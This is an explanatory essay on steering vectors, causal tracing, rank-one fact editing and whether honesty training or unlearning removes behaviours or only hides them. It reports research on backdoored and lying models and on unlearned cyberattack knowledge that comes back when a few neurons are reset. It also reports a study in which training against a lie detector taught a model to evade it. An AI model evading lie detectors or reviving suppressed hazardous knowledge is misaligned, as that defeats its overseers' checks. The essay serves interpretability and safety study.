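A vector that makes a model honest when added is not necessarily the model's representation of honesty. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector that steers a model towards four different tasks, including writing with negative sentiment, depending on how strongly one adds it. Hewitt also trained two vectors that each work for one task but whose sum steers towards an unrelated third task.

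Even with only two neurons, a steering vector's effect can change with its strength. Let x be an activation's position along the vector. Neuron A outputs x − 1 when x is above 1 and 0 otherwise, and neuron B outputs x − 2 when x is above 2 and 0 otherwise. Suppose the model becomes gloomy in proportion to A − 2B and formal in proportion to B. At x = 1.5, A is 0.5 and B is 0, so the model is gloomy. At x = 3, A is 2 and B is 1, so the gloom cancels out and the model is formal. Someone who tested only one strength could therefore mislabel the vector "the gloom direction".

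Hewitt optimized the vectors specifically to produce this result, and nobody has shown that honesty vectors behave the same way. Hewitt replies that an average of activations is not obviously more natural than an optimized vector, and that those who disagree should say what "natural" means. That seems too strong, since an average at least reflects states the model reaches by itself. Still, trying several strengths and checking what else changes is easy, and anyone who claims to have found the honesty direction should do it. Herbster and colleagues found that target and mirror steering worked over a wider range of strengths and layers than fixed steering, which is mildly reassuring.

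A direction can also work well for reading but badly for steering. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues (2026) tried to switch off backdoors, hidden behaviours that a trigger sets off, in 16 models. They built a direction from the six questions in an earlier Anthropic post on using probes to catch backdoored models. Steering along it worked no better than steering along random directions. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but a user who suspected a backdoor would not know the trigger. Harabor and colleagues also warn that multiple-choice tests can miss damage to a model's written answers, so a steady MMLU score is weak evidence that steering is harmless.

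*Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) describes a similar difficulty with a "dishonesty" direction. In a pilot, adding this direction to an honest model had negligible or inconsistent effects across architectures. The pilot measured the rate of incorrect answers on TruthfulQA, so even a strong effect would have concerned accuracy more than honesty. The same limitation applies to the small effects that Ying and colleagues measured when they tested general and specific truth directions on factual answers.

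### Tracing a fact and editing it

Inference-time intervention applies the same push to every token, so one can store the push permanently in the model as a bias, a constant that a layer always adds. Li and colleagues released a model edited this way. Most research on editing, however, has tried to change single facts, because a fact seems like something that could be stored in one place.

The standard method dates from 2022, when Kevin Meng, David Bau and colleagues published one technique for locating a fact in a model and another for rewriting it. The locating technique, causal tracing, is activation patching with a noisy run in place of a lying one. Given "The Space Needle is in downtown", the model predicts "Seattle". Adding random noise to the tokens for "The Space Needle" lowers the probability of "Seattle". The researchers then restore one activation at a time from the clean run and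 measure how much of that probability returns.

The MLPs in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject's name, had especially strong effects. Meng's team concluded that these MLPs store the fact, and designed an edit to match. They treat the MLP's second matrix W as a lookup table. Its input is a key k, which is the pattern of neuron activations for the subject, and its output is a value v = Wk that holds what the model recalls about it. To move the Space Needle to Paris, they find a value v* that makes the model predict "Paris", then replace W with

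W′ = W + (v* − Wk*) × (C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*),

where k* is the key for the Space Needle and C describes how keys usually vary. Multiplying W′ by k* gives exactly v*. The added matrix has rank one, which means that it only ever adds multiples of one fixed vector, v* − Wk*.

The formula also shows where side effects come from. If C is the identity matrix and k* = (1, 0), a key at right angles to k*, such as (0, 1), produces the same output as before. But for the key (0.6, 0.8), the output changes by 60% of v* − Wk*. An edit that makes the model place one landmark in Paris could therefore also push it toward placing a similar landmark there.

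An edit to a model's weights can amount to steering. GPT-6 Astra improved a small Qwen model's mathematics by rewriting some of its MLP weights. *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”* (ZhiW et al., 2026) shows that this edit pushes activations along a fixed direction, with a strength that depends linearly on the current activations. Astra had built the direction to isolate looping, in which the model repeats itself. The edit therefore raised the model's mathematics score by reducing looping, which doesn't show that the model stores its mathematical ability in the changed weights.

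#### The gap between tracing and editing

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Peter Hase and colleagues found that causal tracing, which is meant to find where a model stores a fact, barely predicted which layer was best for editing that fact. Editing should work best where the fact is stored, so they edited facts at different layers and compared the success of each edit with the tracing result for that fact at that layer. Some layers were better for editing than others, largely regardless of where tracing had placed the fact.

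This is less surprising given that the residual stream is a running sum. Suppose three layers add 0, 5 and 0 to the score for "Seattle". Tracing correctly identifies the second layer, but an edit to any of the three that adds 8 to the score for "Paris" makes "Paris" the top answer, because only the total counts. Real layers also transform what earlier ones have written, so some are better places to edit than others, but the edit still doesn't need to be made where the fact is. A successful edit shows that changing certain weights can override an answer, which is different from finding activations that can restore it, as causal tracing does.

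Jingcheng Niu and colleagues raised a related objection to "knowledge neurons" in 2024. Earlier researchers had found these neurons with integrated gradients, the method also used to find the truth neurons, and had changed the facts a model gave by changing the neurons' activity. Niu's team applied the same procedure to grammar, such as whether "this" or "these" fits the next noun, and found neurons with similar effects. They also found that edits to facts often failed to carry over when the statement was reversed or reworded. A model edited to give Canada a new capital, for example, should also be able to name Canada when asked which country that city is the capital of. The team concluded that the neurons hold patterns of wording rather than knowledge.

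### Why honesty is harder to edit than a fact

The natural key for a fact is the name of its subject, but a lie about Canberra, a false excuse for a missed bug and insincere praise for a bad poem have no word in common. A single rank-one edit could affect all three only if their keys shared some component c. The edit could then act on each key in proportion to how much of c it contains. This assumes, as the one-direction view does, that different kinds of lie share a direction. If their keys share nothing that the keys for honest replies lack, each kind of lie needs its own edit.

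The right output is also harder to specify for honesty than for a fact, because it depends on what the model believes. After a successful edit to a fact, the model should always give the same answer, such as "Paris". After a successful edit for honesty, a model asked for the capital of Australia should answer "Canberra" if it believes the capital is Canberra, and "Sydney" if it believes the capital is Sydney. Changing the belief does not make the model more honest, and pushing it towards particular words might make it less honest.

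To see why, let b be +1 if the model believes a statement and −1 if it disbelieves it, and let f be +1 if the model is being honest and −1 if it is lying. The model affirms the statement if f × b is positive and denies it if f × b is negative. Here is a lying model, with two possible repairs.

| Belief | Lying: f × b | Add 2 to the output | Set f to +1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believes the statement (b = +1) | −1, denies it | +1, affirms it | +1, affirms it |
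| Disbelieves the statement (b = −1) | +1, affirms it | +3, affirms it | −1, denies it |

Adding 2 makes the model affirm everything, so this repair would pass any test that used only statements the model believes. Marks and Tegmark deliberately produced the same effect by shifting activations along a truth direction, which made models label false statements "TRUE". An edit for honesty would have to act on f, which determines how a belief becomes a statement. The 46 attention heads that Campbell and colleagues patched may implement something like f, but they may also select the answer word.

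Broad retraining does not require finding f. In *Evaluating Honesty and Lie Detection in AI Models*, Anthropic researchers tested several methods in five settings where models say things they believe to be false. Simple methods worked best, and general fine-tuning for honesty raised honesty from 27% to 65%, so the share of responses that were not honest fell by about half. Target steering cut dishonesty on MASK by about 60%. The tests and models differ, so these figures do not establish which method is better, but they do not suggest that only retraining works.

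Herbster and colleagues acknowledge that earlier studies found steering weaker than prompting or fine-tuning, but attribute this to the examples and layers those studies used. For many models trained to lie, Cooney and colleagues could not rule out that the model has no hidden belief. If it has none, steering and fine-tuning could both change its answers without making it more honest.

A behaviour learned by retraining a whole network can also have a narrow mechanism. Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in several fine-tuned models with the same neuron in the original. The models had learned unwanted behaviours, including backdoors and a general tendency to misbehave after narrow training. They found that fine-tuning had reused the neurons' existing functions. If honesty training works the same way, it may adjust every weight in the network but work mostly through a few existing neurons.

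### Removing a behaviour or hiding it

An edit that stops a model from lying may remove its tendency to lie, or may only block the lies in some circumstances. The clearest evidence for the second possibility comes from unlearning, which is training meant to remove hazardous knowledge. Shone and Dunlap examined public models that had supposedly unlearned information about cyberattacks, and concluded that most of the methods they tested hide the knowledge instead of removing it.

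凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, includes some of the figures. In the usual test, a model picks one of four lettered options, and some of the unlearned models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing. The researchers then removed the letters and compared the probabilities each model gave to the full text of each answer. Of 23 unlearned models, 14 still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning.

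The methods hid the knowledge in two main ways. In some models, text about cybersecurity acted as a trigger that disrupted the model's computation, much as a backdoor does. In others, the right answer seemed to form partway through the network, and the last layers suppressed it. For two of the methods, the change was largely a shift along one direction. Removing that shift raised the share of questions on which the right answer ranked first from 32–47% to 72–84%. In a few models, resetting a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons brought back some of the answers.

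*AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (Hughes, 2026) describes a similar result from Microsoft Research. Models that seemed to have forgotten something appeared to remember it when researchers changed the questions and used strategic prompts.

A very small part of a network can therefore control whether a hidden behaviour appears, which makes it harder to infer where the behaviour is located from a small edit that changes it. If resetting a few dozen neurons restores an answer, those neurons control whether the model gives the answer, but the knowledge itself may be spread over many others. Similarly, a small edit that stopped a model from lying could block the lies while leaving the process that produces them intact elsewhere.

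For honesty, though, a gate might be good enough. Hazardous knowledge is dangerous as long as it remains in the model, because someone may find a way to extract it. The ability to produce falsehoods is not dangerous in the same way. Honest people have it too, and a model needs it to write fiction, play a character or explain what a flat-earther believes. But the gate has to stay shut when the model has a reason to deceive someone, including in situations unlike those in its training, and it may not. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors Can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) found that training a model against a lie detector can make it honest or teach it to evade the detector, depending on the conditions.

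Researchers could test the gate directly with the methods of the unlearning study. They would train a model to be honest, compare its neurons with those of the earlier version, and reset the few that had changed most. If the model started lying again about only one subject, the training had probably built a separate gate for that subject. If it started lying again about every subject, it would have something close to a single gate for honesty, even if its beliefs and its skill at lying were spread across the whole network.
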